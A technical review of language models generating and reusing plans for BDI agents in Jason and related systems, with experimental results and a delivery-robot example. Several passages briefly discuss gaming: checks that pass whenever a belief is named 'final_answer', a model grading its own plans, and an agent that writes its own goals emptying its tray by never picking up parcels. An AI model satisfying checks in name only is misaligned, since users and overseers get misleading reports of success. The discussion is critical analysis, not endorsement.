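According to the documentation for Jason, the interpreter handles a test goal by first looking for a matching belief. It finds none here, so it posts an event, for which p4 is relevant. It then looks for a value of `Dir` that makes p4's context condition true. By default, according to lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, the interpreter takes the first applicable option and fills in the variables with the match that made it applicable. So p4 returns the first free direction the interpreter finds.

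This alone can keep the robot from ever getting home. For example, the robot might start in the middle of an empty five-by-five grid, with an interpreter that always tries north first, then north-west, north-east, west, east and the southern directions. The robot takes two steps north and reaches the top edge. The three northern directions are now blocked, so it goes west until it reaches the corner, where the first free direction is east. After one step east, west is free again and comes earlier in the order, so the robot returns to the corner. If home is in that corner, the robot will have seen it on the way. If home is in any of the other three corners, the robot moves back and forth between these two cells forever and never finds it.

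A different order would produce a different route. The order may also change during a run as the agent gains and loses percepts, but this would not make the choice random either. The agent needs a source of random numbers. If `move` is its only action, the model is not allowed to invent such a source, so a programmer has to provide it.

In Battistini's version of the task, the robot has a second action, `getDirectionToMove`, which selects a free direction at random, so the model doesn't need to invent a subgoal. A person wrote the reference solution, which consists of p1, p2 and a version of p3 that uses this action.

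### When should the agent call the model?

Ciatto and colleagues describe two ways to trigger the procedure. In the on-demand version, the programmer writes an action called `generate_plan` into the body of a rule. For example, one of Battistini's agents has a rule for printing the numbers from zero to ten, and the body of that rule only requests a plan from the model. The programmer decides when the agent may consult the model, and anyone reading the plan library can see which goals depend on the model. Generated rules can also contain `generate_plan`, but then the model has to select which parts of a task to leave for later.

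In the reactive version, the agent calls the procedure automatically when it has no applicable plan. Ciatto and colleagues express this as a rule for handling failures, which in slightly simplified form is:

```
-!Goal : missing_plan_for(Goal)
    <- generate_plan(Goal); !Goal.
```

When a goal fails for lack of a plan, the agent calls the language model to generate one and pursues the goal again. If generation fails, the intention fails, as it would have without the model. A generated plan can include a new subgoal that has no plan yet, since the agent will call the model again when it reaches that subgoal. However, nobody can tell from the program which goals will lead to a call.

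Whether the reactive version would help the robot outside the locked lab depends on what counts as a missing plan. Rule r8 for entering a room is relevant there but not applicable, because the lab is locked. By Ciatto and colleagues' description, this should trigger the procedure. The prototype in Battistini's thesis, however, calls the model only if no rule matches the goal. If rules match but their conditions are false, it only records which conditions failed, so the robot would remain stuck. The prototype also reacts only to goals to achieve, so it would not have generated p4, which answers a test goal.

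This caution is reasonable because the interpreter cannot tell why the programmer restricted r8 to unlocked rooms. She may not have thought of key cards, or she may have wanted to keep the robot out of a locked laboratory. A model that sees only the rule can't reliably tell which reason applies either. With the on-demand version, the programmer can decide whether the model should generate plans for locked rooms by adding or omitting a rule that calls `generate_plan` for them.

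Battistini also proposes a proactive trigger, which the prototype does not include. A background intention would look for goals that have no plan and generate plans for them before the agent needs them. This could reduce waiting time, but a goal would still fail if the agent reached it before its plan was ready.

### What happens while the model is working?

In Battistini's tests, the model took 1.5 seconds to answer on average and 6.1 seconds at most. If the whole reasoning cycle stopped for that long, the agent would not process percepts or respond to anything urgent. Ciatto and colleagues therefore recommend suspending only the intention that is waiting for the plan.

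For example, the post robot may be in the hall waiting for a plan to enter the lab when its battery runs low. If only the delivery is suspended, the agent still notices the new belief `battery(low)`, and r7 sends the robot to the dock. If the whole cycle is suspended, the robot stays where it is until the answer arrives, which could take much longer if the network connection fails.

A drawback is that the agent's situation can change during the call. The prompt described a robot in the hall, but the robot may be at the dock by the time the plan arrives. A rule that begins with `!at(hall)` will still work, but one that assumes the robot is already there may fail. A well-written context condition would stop the agent from using the second rule when the robot is elsewhere, but the model has to write that condition too.

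An agent's reasoning cycle can be very fast when the agent has all its plans in advance. Nazzaro, Gatti and Ferrando showed this in *VEsNA Goes Very Fast* (EMAS workshop, 2026) by having Jason agents race simulated Formula One cars against one another without changing Jason's reasoning cycle. They used VEsNA, a toolkit that connects Jason to game engines (Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, *The Secret Life of Traces*, 2026).

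The agents received short symbolic percepts about curves and nearby cars, and chose when to brake, accelerate, overtake, defend a position or switch to another racing line. Nazzaro and colleagues report that the racing was competitive, and that they could give drivers different styles by labelling plans as aggressive or calm. However, the simulator handled the physics and low-level car control, and intervened as a last resort to prevent collisions. The study is therefore evidence that a BDI agent can make tactical decisions quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could drive a car.

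A language model could not make such decisions at this speed. At 300 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 125 metres in 1.5 seconds and half a kilometre in six. An agent that suspends a single intention could request a new overtaking manoeuvre for a later lap and keep racing while it waits, but suspending the intention does not help if the agent needs a plan for the next corner.

Agents controlled by a language model have the opposite problem. At the same workshop, Tonelli, Ricci and Ciortea pointed out that these agents usually stop reasoning while they wait for a tool to return a result. Their architecture, S-ORA, lets tools run in the background while the agent observes changes in its surroundings. A BDI agent can already do this because it keeps its intentions separate.

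### Twenty attempts to get home

Ciatto and colleagues tested the reactive version on the grid with four language models, five times each. The robot started without any plans, and a run succeeded if the robot reached home. The table gives per-run averages for the generated plans. A plan counts as general if it uses variables instead of fixed names such as `home`.

| Source of plans | Runs that reached home | Plans | General plans | Invented goals | Invented beliefs |
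|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reference solution | always | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The experiment shows that a language model can write AgentSpeak rules that an interpreter can run and that achieve a simple goal. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 48%. Gemini succeeded once, and its interval extends up to 72%. Newer models have also replaced all four, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

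Ciatto and colleagues found it paradoxical that Gemini wrote the most general plans and had the lowest success rate. But GPT-4.1, which had the highest success rate, also wrote only general plans. A rule is general if it contains variables, so it can be general and still be wrong. If the model left out the last step of p3, `!reach(Obj)`, the rule would be just as general, but the robot would move one step and stop, and the goal would still count as achieved. This would happen for every object, not only for home.

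The test also didn't measure the benefit of general plans, since the robot only ever had to find home. A rule for `reach(home)` works as well as a rule for `reach(Obj)` unless the robot also has to reach another object, such as the box.

Battistini's larger test supports the same conclusion. It had 360 runs on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, home in one corner and the robot in the middle. Battistini kept GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 from the smaller experiment and replaced the other models with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek wrote almost no general plans, but with the most detailed prompt it succeeded as often as GPT-4.1, in 80% of runs.

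DeepSeek's successful plans were also far more efficient, which the success rate doesn't show. They took 38 steps on average, close to the reference solution's 33, while GPT-4.1's took 1,033. Battistini suggests that general solutions are sometimes less efficient, but with one task and four models it is hard to separate the effect of generality from that of other differences between the plans.

In both tests, a language model also rated how closely the generated plans resembled the reference solution, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored highest in the smaller test, at 0.60, which Ciatto and colleagues take as a sign that its plans are reusable. In the larger test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average rating, but it also had the lowest success rate and was the model giving the ratings. These scores are therefore poor evidence that a plan works.

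A generated plan needed further plans, as p3 needed p4, in only eight of the 360 runs. The robot did not reach home in any of these eight, and in one the agent called the model nine times. Eight runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that an agent can build a hierarchy of plans by requesting missing plans one at a time.

Battistini's test comes from the same group and uses the same task, so it is not an independent replication. Neither experiment included moving obstacles or several goals at once, so neither tested the advice about suspending a single intention. All 360 runs together cost about one dollar (DeepSeek was free), so larger tests would be affordable.

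### What the programmer still writes

A programmer who uses the procedure still has to provide the actions, the code that produces percepts, and normally an initial set of plans. Ciatto and colleagues also ask her to explain in plain language what each goal, belief and action means, which an ordinary BDI program does not need. They think she should write these explanations herself because automatic ones might not match what she intended.

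JaKtA has special constructs for this purpose. For the post robot's belief about closed doors, the programmer might write:

```
admissible {
    +fact { "closed"("Place") }.meaning {
        "the door to ${args[0]} is closed"
    }
}
```

The word `admissible` means that the agent may come to have beliefs of this form, whether or not it has any now. `${args[0]}` stands for whatever is in the brackets, so a single template can describe the belief in general and produce "the door to lab is closed" when the agent believes `closed(lab)`. The programmer can add advice in separate remarks, such as how to use a particular action. The interpreter ignores all of this text, which only goes into the prompt.

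These descriptions are optional in the language, but Battistini's results suggest they are essential in practice. He compared prompts with only the names, prompts that added descriptions, and prompts that added both descriptions and remarks. The table shows how often the robot reached home, excluding the eight runs with more than one call.

| Model | Names only | With descriptions | With descriptions and remarks |
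|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Each figure comes from about thirty runs, ten at each of three temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The best combinations reached 100%, but over only about ten runs each.

The results in the first column suggest that a language model can't reliably plan from names alone. The names in this task, such as `reach`, `home` and `move`, are very clear, but three of the four models never succeeded. Many real programs have more obscure names. A newer model might do better without descriptions, but it would still have to guess what the programmer meant.

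The exact wording of a description matters too. Ciatto and colleagues suggest describing `reach(Obj)` as a situation in which the agent perceives the object in its surroundings. A model could reasonably conclude from this that the robot may stop as soon as it sees home in the next cell. Battistini's stricter description requires the object to be in the robot's own position and includes the belief that expresses this, `there_is(Object, here)`. The programmer thus specifies the state to be reached, much as she would for a classical planner. Here, though, neither the language model nor the interpreter checks that the plan will reach that state.

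## Can the agent keep, reuse and improve the plans it is given?

An agent can easily keep a generated plan in its library after using it, and reusing the plan saves time when the same request comes up again. How useful the stored plan is depends on how the language model wrote it and what the agent stores with it. There is much less evidence that agents can apply old plans to new tasks or improve them without help.

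### What it takes to keep a plan

Suppose the post robot is outside the locked lab one evening, and its programmer has allowed a language model to write a rule for getting in. The model's answer uses only actions the robot already has:

```
@g1 +!enter(lab) : true
    <- ring_bell(lab); .wait(30000); drive_in(lab).
```

Someone in the lab hears the bell and opens the door, and the robot delivers parcel 7. This is fine for one evening, but g1 is a poor rule to keep. It contains the name `lab` instead of a variable, so it is useless for other rooms. Its context condition is always true, so it also applies during working hours, when the robot could simply drive in. Fixing both problems gives a better rule:

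```
@g2 +!enter(Room) : not unlocked(Room)
    <- ring_bell(Room); .wait(30000); drive_in(Room).
```

Even g2 may be too general. It worked because somebody was in the lab, but the agent can't tell from one success whether the person, the room or the time of day made the difference. So the agent needs a record of when the rule succeeded and failed, like the one Singh and colleagues used for plans written by people.

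The agent also needs a way to remove rules that fail or interfere with others. If g1 stays in the library beside r8, both apply when the lab is unlocked, and Jason selects whichever comes first. If that is g1, the robot rings at an unlocked door and waits half a minute. The prototype of Ciatto and colleagues would keep both rules, because their context conditions differ.

### Remembering what worked in a smart home

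The best measurements of reuse come from software that controls lights and blinds. *AmI HMAS* (Florea, Sorici and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive requests such as "it's too dark in here" and use a language model to plan which devices to operate. A fixed state machine determines what the agents do next, so they are not strictly BDI agents, but their designers had to solve the same storage problem. The plans are behaviour trees, a format from robotics and video games in which branching nodes run actions and checks in order, in parallel or as alternatives.

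After a plan runs successfully, the software stores a record of each action with the request, the device and the setting. If the request was vague, the record also includes the state of the devices in the room at the time. When a new request arrives, the software looks for stored requests with a similar meaning. If it finds suitable ones, it can build the new plan from their records without calling the language model.

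Florea and colleagues tested this with 17 requests in two simulated rooms, a laboratory and a study. Three of the requests were impossible, such as turning on a heater that did not exist. The averages in the table leave out requests that the software rejected as impossible.

| Test | Requests | Planned without the model | Model calls | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stored records | 17 | 0 | 18 | 2,449 ms |
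| Same requests again | 17 | 12 | 5 | 337 ms |
| Study only, with records from the laboratory | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1,789 ms |

In the second test, only two of the 14 possible requests still needed the model: dimming the light by 20, which depends on its current brightness, and asking whether the light was on. The saving is large, but the requests were the same as before, so the test shows little about how the agent would handle new ones. A plan counted as successful if it was well formed and addressed the right devices, and nobody checked whether it would have satisfied a person in the room.

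The stored conditions can be too specific. A sample record for turning on the laboratory light requires the light to be off and its brightness setting to be exactly 40. The software applies such conditions strictly, so the record could not be used at a setting of 41. Florea and colleagues plan to have the software select the conditions that matter, which is the same problem as deciding why g2 worked.

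In the third test, the agent in the study received the laboratory's records. The devices there had different addresses from those in the laboratory, so the records could serve only as hints in the prompt. Planning took 17.7% less time than it had in the same room without hints, and the plans for all five possible requests were correct.

However, the hints led to a mistake on one of the impossible requests. The study's light has no brightness setting, so without the hints the software had correctly refused to "increase the brightness". With them, the language model produced a plan to change the light's colour instead, and the reported success rate of 100% includes this plan. Such hints can therefore make an agent worse at recognising what it cannot do, and a test that counts only completed plans will not detect the problem.

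### Plans with blanks to fill in

An agent can also store whole plans. *InstAgent* (2026), a system for teams of different kinds of robot, saves a behaviour tree after the robots have executed it and the software has verified that the goal was met. It stores the tree with a document describing when the tree applies. The system can then adapt the tree for later tasks and save the new version.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) tried to make their agent's plans general from the start. The agent, built at the University of Utah, answers questions by searching the web, reading files and calculating. A language model carries out most of the reasoning cycle, and nobody writes plans for the agent beforehand.

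The main example is the question of how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at its closest if he could keep up his record pace forever. The model first extracts two kinds of belief from the question. Abstract beliefs describe the type of problem, for instance that it involves looking up a value, computing a ratio and rounding. Concrete beliefs store values under names that are supposed to describe a role, such as `numerator`, rather than a particular thing, such as the distance to the Moon.

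This separation should let the agent reuse the plan for other questions with the same structure, such as how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara. A plan whose context condition mentions only ratios and rounding should match both questions, and the concrete beliefs should supply the details.

To find a plan, the software puts the entire library into a prompt and asks the model for one that fits the type of goal and both kinds of belief. If there is none, the model writes a plan as a graph, in which each step lists the steps that have to finish before it. The plan for the Kipchoge question has five:

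| Step | Waits for | Task | Belief that must exist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | look up Kipchoge's marathon pace | `denominator` |
| 2 | nothing | look up the Moon's smallest distance | `numerator` |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | divide the distance by the pace | `raw_result` |
| 4 | 3 | round to the nearest thousand hours | `rounded_result` |
| 5 | 4 | give the answer | `final_answer` |

The first two steps can run at the same time. After each step, the software checks the condition in the last column, regardless of whether the model's output reports success. About 90% of the conditions have this simple form, so the software can check them by matching text patterns. For the rest, it tries a logic program and, as a last resort, another call to a language model. If a check fails, the agent looks for a plan again, using the beliefs it has gathered so far.

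The simple check is fast and reliable, but it only confirms that a belief with the right name exists, so any number stored as `denominator` will pass.

By default, the model reviews the library after every three goals. The prompt includes how often each plan was used, how often it succeeded and failed, and what happened in recent attempts. The model then keeps, revises or removes each plan. The library is an ordinary file, so a new agent can start with a copy of it. Lawton and colleagues call this seeding.

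The sample plan is less general than it is meant to be. Its context condition would fit the snail question, but its first two steps still name Kipchoge and the Moon. An agent following them would compute how long a man needs to run to the Moon and give that as the answer for the snail's journey across the Sahara. This would be worse than finding no matching plan, since the model would then at least write a new one.

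The belief names also cause trouble. In the sample output, the pace and the distance are both called `target_entity`. The agent merges new beliefs into its store by name, so if it merges these two that way, the second will overwrite the first.

### Did the library help?

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. People answer about 95% of the questions at this level correctly. The agent's language model was Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

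In the first run, the agent could try each question up to three times, and a language model revised the plan after a wrong answer. The agent answered seven of the 53 questions correctly (13.2%) and finished with 52 plans. A new agent that started with these plans and had one attempt at each question answered five correctly (9.4%). An agent that started with an empty plan library also answered five correctly.

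The higher figure for the first run is weak evidence of learning. Six of that run's seven correct answers came in the first round, one in the second and none in the third. The revisions also relied on knowing which answers were wrong, which an agent in ordinary use usually doesn't know.

The tie between the other two runs doesn't prove that the library was useless. Each agent answered five of the 53 questions correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 4% to 20%, and the library could have moderately helped or harmed performance. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the plans and the questions had too little in common for the library to help. This is surprising because the plans came from the same 53 questions. If they are right, the agent had trouble reusing plans even on questions that an earlier agent had attempted. The total of 52 plans also suggests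 that few served more than one question, although the agent may have written several for some questions and removed others.

Lawton and colleagues place more weight on how the two agents reasoned. On the Kipchoge question, the agent without a library looked up the speed of light instead of a marathon pace and arrived at 0.000356 hours, or about 1.3 seconds, which is the time light takes to travel the Moon's average distance. The agent with the library looked up the right quantities and answered 16.95. The expected answer was 17, so both agents scored zero.

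The second answer is much better, but the agent that produced it already had a plan for that question, so it is an example of recall. To test transfer, researchers would have to build the library from some questions and use it on others with the same structure, like the one about the snail. Lawton and colleagues propose comparing libraries of several sizes and giving a small model the plans written by a larger one. The second idea seems especially practical, since an expensive model would have to write each plan only once.

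### Which plans should go?

Most of the Utah agent's failures had little to do with its plans. The most common cause was a web search that returned the wrong information or nothing at all. The agent also often searched the web for data that was in a file it had been given.

This makes the success counts hard to interpret, because a good plan gets a bad record when the search engine fails. If every attempt had the overall success rate of 9.4%, a plan would fail three times in a row about three-quarters of the time. The reviewing model's input also includes what happened in recent attempts, so it may detect that the search was at fault. However, Lawton and colleagues did not measure how often it removes the right plans.

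A bad plan can also be recorded as successful, because a goal typically counts as satisfied once the agent has a belief called `final_answer`. Without an answer key, the plan that used the speed of light would look like a success.

A growing library also increases the number of tokens each search uses. The Utah agent sends its whole library to the model at every search, whereas an ordinary BDI interpreter looks up rules by name. At 200 tokens per plan, 52 plans take up about 10,000 tokens, and a thousand would take up 200,000.

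Duplicate plans are also likely. The model makes up a name for each type of goal, such as `compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding`, and the agent can reuse a stored plan only if its type matches the new goal's. If the model calls the same type `lookup_and_divide` next time, the agent may miss the old plan and write a second one. In the first run, the agent worked on eight questions at once and merged the resulting plans, so some could easily have been duplicates.

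### A window left open for a bird

A plan can achieve its goal every time and still be wrong. *Towards Operationalizing Accountability for Self-Improving Multi-Agent Systems*, a short paper by Ciortea and Cranefield for the 2026 EMAS workshop, describes an agent that wastes energy by heating a room while a window is tilted open. The developer who wrote the agent's heating skill did not think of the window.

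When the waste is discovered, another agent asks those involved to account for it in plain language. A language model evaluates the accounts and produces feedback, which a language model then uses to rewrite the heating skill. Ciortea and Cranefield built the system in JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason agents with models of their environment and organisation. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues had earlier added accountability to the platform to make applications more robust, in *Robust JaCaMo Applications via Exceptions and Accountability* (2023). *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a broader research programme for agents that could take part in such exchanges themselves and benefit from them.

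With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, the agent learned to check the window and close it before heating in 90% of cases. It also learned to close a window during heating in 90% of cases.

In a harder version, a person had left the window open so that a bird could fly out. The agent was supposed to stop or delay the heating and leave the window open. It learned to do this in 80% of the cases that Ciortea and Cranefield call prescriptive, apparently those in which the heating was not yet on, but in only 40% of corrective cases. In 40% of cases, it learned to turn the heating back on after the person had closed the window.

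These preliminary results come from one scenario, but they show a limit of learning from success counts. Closing the window always stops the waste, so a plan to close it would have a perfect record while the bird was still in the room, and the person's explanation was the only evidence against the plan.

The agent also has to turn an explanation into a rule with the right context condition. The window should stay open because this person wants it open now, and the agent needs a way to find out when that changes. The heating that never comes back on is like a mistake the post robot's programmer could easily have made in r7, by suspending the delivery and forgetting the line that resumes it.

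### Agents that write their own goals

In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) let a language model change much more than plans. Their BDI agent has a separate evolution module, which starts when the agent perceives something it cannot interpret or use with its existing knowledge and goals. The module can revise how the agent interprets percepts, add goals and ways of choosing between them, and write code for new actions. The agent then tries the new behaviour, keeps it if it works and discards it otherwise.

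A prototype was tested in an environment modelled on Deliveroo.js, a game in which agents collect and deliver parcels. The agent started with a description of the environment and a small set of programming functions, but no goals. It found workable goals and generated code that achieved them.

The difference from Ciatto and colleagues' ban on new actions is smaller than it sounds, because the generated code can still act only through the functions the agent started with. For example, a post robot with such a module could write a new action that combines driving and ringing.

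The prototype had trouble passing working behaviour on to later versions of the agent, which Robol and Giorgini call behavioural inheritance. The prototype also became less robust as the environment grew more complex. They give no success rates, so it is hard to judge how serious these problems were.

The parts of a BDI program are connected only by names, which is likely to cause trouble. Suppose the module improves the post robot's perception but also renames the belief `closed(Place)` to `blocked(Place)`. After that, r6 never applies, and the robot drives at every closed door, as it did at the glass one. The interpreter reports no error. A programmer could catch the mistake by rerunning old tests after the change, but an agent that judges only its newest behaviour won't detect it until the robot reaches the next closed door.

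Robol and Giorgini suggest better memory and more robust selection as remedies. But selection needs a standard, which is hard to provide when the agent also writes the goals. For example, a post robot that gave itself the goal of keeping its tray empty could achieve it by never picking up a parcel.

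## How can people instruct the agent in ordinary language?

The people who know a building best often can't program. A receptionist may know that the lab locks its door at five and that a technician will open it for anyone who phones, but she could not write or correct r8. Plans that a language model writes rely on guesses about such facts. A model can also help her supply the facts herself, either by interpreting rules she writes in English or by translating what she types into the agent's formal language.

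### Rules in structured English

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, took the first approach. Their agent, NatBDI, stores its beliefs and its plan rules as English sentences. Fixed keywords mark the parts of a rule, as in this slightly reworded example:

```
IF your task is to fetch the metal pot
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
    AND you see a closed cupboard
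THEN:
    open the cupboard
    take the metal pot
```

The three parts correspond to the triggering event, context condition and body of an AgentSpeak rule. A rule for melting water can include the line `PLAN TO fetch the metal pot`, which posts a subgoal. Every other line in the body is a command that the agent passes to its environment, so the rule's author still has to know which commands work there.

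Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a house in which an agent carries out school science experiments. After each action, ScienceWorld describes the agent's location. NatBDI splits the description into sentences and replaces its previous beliefs with them.

### When does one sentence follow from another?

ScienceWorld's description contains "this room is called the kitchen", while the rule requires "you are in the kitchen". An AgentSpeak interpreter compares symbols, so it would find no match. NatBDI instead gives both sentences to a natural language inference model, a neural network trained to predict whether one sentence entails another.

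In this field, one sentence entails another if someone who reads the first would normally accept the second. This is looser than logical consequence. For example, most people who read that several airlines in a poll saw their costs rise would accept that some companies in the poll reported higher costs, although a company's costs can rise without the company reporting it.

Entailment also has a direction, since toasting bread entails heating it but people can heat bread without toasting it. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-World Goal-Oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* adds this kind of inference to classical planning, which would otherwise not match the goal "heat the bread" with an action called "toast the bread".

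Inference models usually choose between three answers: entailment, contradiction and neutral. NatBDI treats the last two as a plain no. It compares every condition of a rule with every belief, and the rule is applicable if:

```
for every condition c, there is some belief b such that b entails c
```

For the rule about the metal pot, the correct answers are:

| Belief | "You are in the kitchen" | "You see a closed cupboard" |
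|---|---|---|
| This room is called the kitchen | yes | no |
| You see a cupboard, and the cupboard door is closed | no | yes |
| You see a freezer, and the freezer door is closed | no | no |

Both columns contain a yes, so the agent can use the rule.

### A sentence that almost fits

Suppose the cupboard is already open. Every entry in the second column should then be "no", but the sentence about the freezer differs by only one noun from a sentence that would match. If the inference model wrongly classifies it as a match, the agent selects a rule that doesn't apply. This error can't happen in AgentSpeak, where `closed(freezer)` never matches `closed(cupboard)`.

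Ichida and colleagues point out that inference models can rely on shared words as a shortcut. In their example, "you see a pot" entails "you see a container", and the two sentences share three words. The reverse pair shares the same words, but the entailment does not hold, because the container might be a wooden cup, which should not go on a stove.

Opening an open cupboard does little harm, but other mistakes could do more. The post robot might have a rule to enter the lab if "the lab is unlocked", and someone might have told it that "the lab is unlocked from nine to five". At eight in the evening, an inference model could easily treat this statement as meeting the condition, and the robot would drive into the locked door.

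The method has two further limits. Each condition has to follow from a single belief, so the result can depend on where the software splits the text. If "you see a cupboard" and "its door is closed" become separate beliefs, a condition that needs both will fail. The template also joins conditions only with `AND`, so it has no equivalent of AgentSpeak's `not`, which holds when a belief is absent. In NatBDI, "the lab is not closed" holds only if some belief entails it.

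### Thirteen rules and 457 rounds of training

When no rule applies or a rule fails, NatBDI switches to a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The policy picks one action at a time, for at most 50 actions.

Ichida and colleagues used two of ScienceWorld's 30 tasks. In the easier one, the agent has to find a non-living thing and put it in a particular container. In the harder one, it has to melt a substance such as water or mercury, which requires a suitable container and a working heat source. They trained the policy for 242 episodes on the easier task and tested 75 variations of it. For the harder task, they trained the policy for 457 episodes and tested nine variations. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect and the agent gets partial credit for partial progress.

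| Task | Plan rules | Score earned by rules | Score earned by learned policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Find | 15 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The learned policy did fairly well on the easier task, partly because just picking up a non-living thing earns half the score. It achieved almost nothing on the harder task, where 13 rules made a very large difference.

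The rules took less human effort and relied on more prior knowledge than these numbers suggest. Ichida and colleagues based them on step-by-step solutions that ScienceWorld's creators had published, and a search program generated the rules for moving between rooms.

The paper doesn't report how much training the rules saved. With the full set of rules, however, the policy added nothing to the score on either task, so the agent would have done as well without any training. More training would not have replaced the rules, because the policy's score on the melting task stayed about the same however long it trained, and its score on the easier task eventually fell.

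The policy also failed as a fallback. With 13 rules, it took an average of 16.67 actions per variation of the melting task, which is consistent with using all 50 actions in three of the nine variations and none in the others. It scored nothing in those three. The rules did not cover every variation in which the stove is broken. Writing rules in English makes them easier to read, but it doesn't help the author anticipate such cases.

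### The cost of a weak interpreter

The same rules were much less useful with smaller inference models. The table's second column gives each model's accuracy on a standard natural language inference test.

| Inference model | Accuracy on standard test | Find | Melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (22 million parameters) | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT (110 million) | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa (355 million) | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

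A difference of less than nine percentage points on the standard test corresponded to an almost threefold difference on the melting task, partly because a wrong early choice prevents the agent from reaching later subgoals. With RoBERTa, the agent used between five and six rules per attempt at melting. If it selected each rule correctly 90% of the time, it would get six in a row right 53% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 26%.

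A larger language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes down in English what should be true after its next action. A language model then checks this against what the agent observes. With GPT-4 on ScienceWorld, the agent failed mostly because these checks were inaccurate. Jeong and colleagues warn that the checker can accept observations that match only superficially. Even so, they estimate the agent's score would fall from 59.2 to 15.7 out of 100 without the checks.

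In their experience, conditions that described a single observable change worked best. By this standard, "the cupboard door is closed" is a better condition than "the kitchen is ready". The checker handled abstract descriptions poorly, and very detailed ones added calls to the model without improving accuracy.

### Would the rules still help?

NatBDI's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Its learned policy used the best method known for ScienceWorld at the time, but Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 "mostly saturates" the benchmark without rules like NatBDI's.

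Results are lower when only complete success counts. In *State2State*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report rates of 49% for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that they trained in ScienceWorld. These models are no longer the strongest, but even compared with them, a policy that scores 0.03 on melting is a poor baseline. To find out what English rules add today, researchers would have to test a current language model with and without them.

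In January 2026, a replication of NatBDI was still only planned. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a student project proposal from the University of Manchester, suggests rebuilding NatBDI in an existing agent platform such as Jason and trying more of the ScienceWorld tasks. If time allows, the project would also have the agent ask a person what to do when it has no suitable rule, and add the answer to its plan library.

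### Talking to an agent that already exists

Unlike NatBDI, which needs its own interpreter, ChatBDI adds conversation to existing Jason programs. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando outlined the design in *ChatBDI* (2025) and described the full system and its evaluation in *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025).

Jason agents already exchange formal messages in a format called KQML. Each message has a sender, a receiver, some content, and a speech act that determines what the receiver does with the content. With `tell`, the receiver adds the content to its beliefs. With `achieve`, it adopts the content as a goal, and with `askOne`, it looks for a matching belief to send back.

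ChatBDI adds an interpreter agent to the system. The interpreter first sends the other agents a few plan rules that let them list their beliefs and triggering events and report messages they can't process. It sends them with the speech act `tellHow`, which adds a rule to the receiver's plan library, so nobody has to edit the agents' source code. In one demonstration, however, Gatti and colleagues added two plans by hand so that an agent could accept requests to build a house.

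In their main example, a user named Giacomo types a message to a software agent called `maria`. He writes that there is a bid of 255 euros for the flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. The translation works as follows:

1. The interpreter agent asks `maria` for its vocabulary. This includes an earlier belief, `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`.
2. An embedding model converts Giacomo's sentence and each item of the vocabulary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The earlier bid is the closest match. If nothing were close enough, Giacomo would see a message that the system had not understood him.
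3. A language model classifies the speech act. Giacomo is stating a fact, so it should choose `tell`.
4. The language model replaces the details of the earlier bid with Giacomo's, which gives `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.
5. The interpreter agent sends the message to `maria` as if it came directly from Giacomo.

The agent `maria` now has a new belief, and its own plan rules determine what happens next. Suppose a rule makes `maria` accept the bid and send back a `tell` message with the content `accepted(paris, athens, 255)`. The language model translates this into English, and Giacomo reads that `maria` has accepted his bid of 255 euros for the flight from Paris to Athens.

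Although the language model only translates and does not choose the agent's intentions, a mistranslation can give the agent a goal that nobody wanted. If the model had produced `achieve` with the content `place_bid(...)`, Jason would have added a goal, and `maria` would have tried to place a bid itself.

Users can also ask how an agent would handle an event. ChatBDI then retrieves the relevant plan rule, and the language model explains it in English. The explanation is based on the code the agent will run, so it is more trustworthy than a language model's account of its own behaviour, although the model can still describe the rule wrongly.

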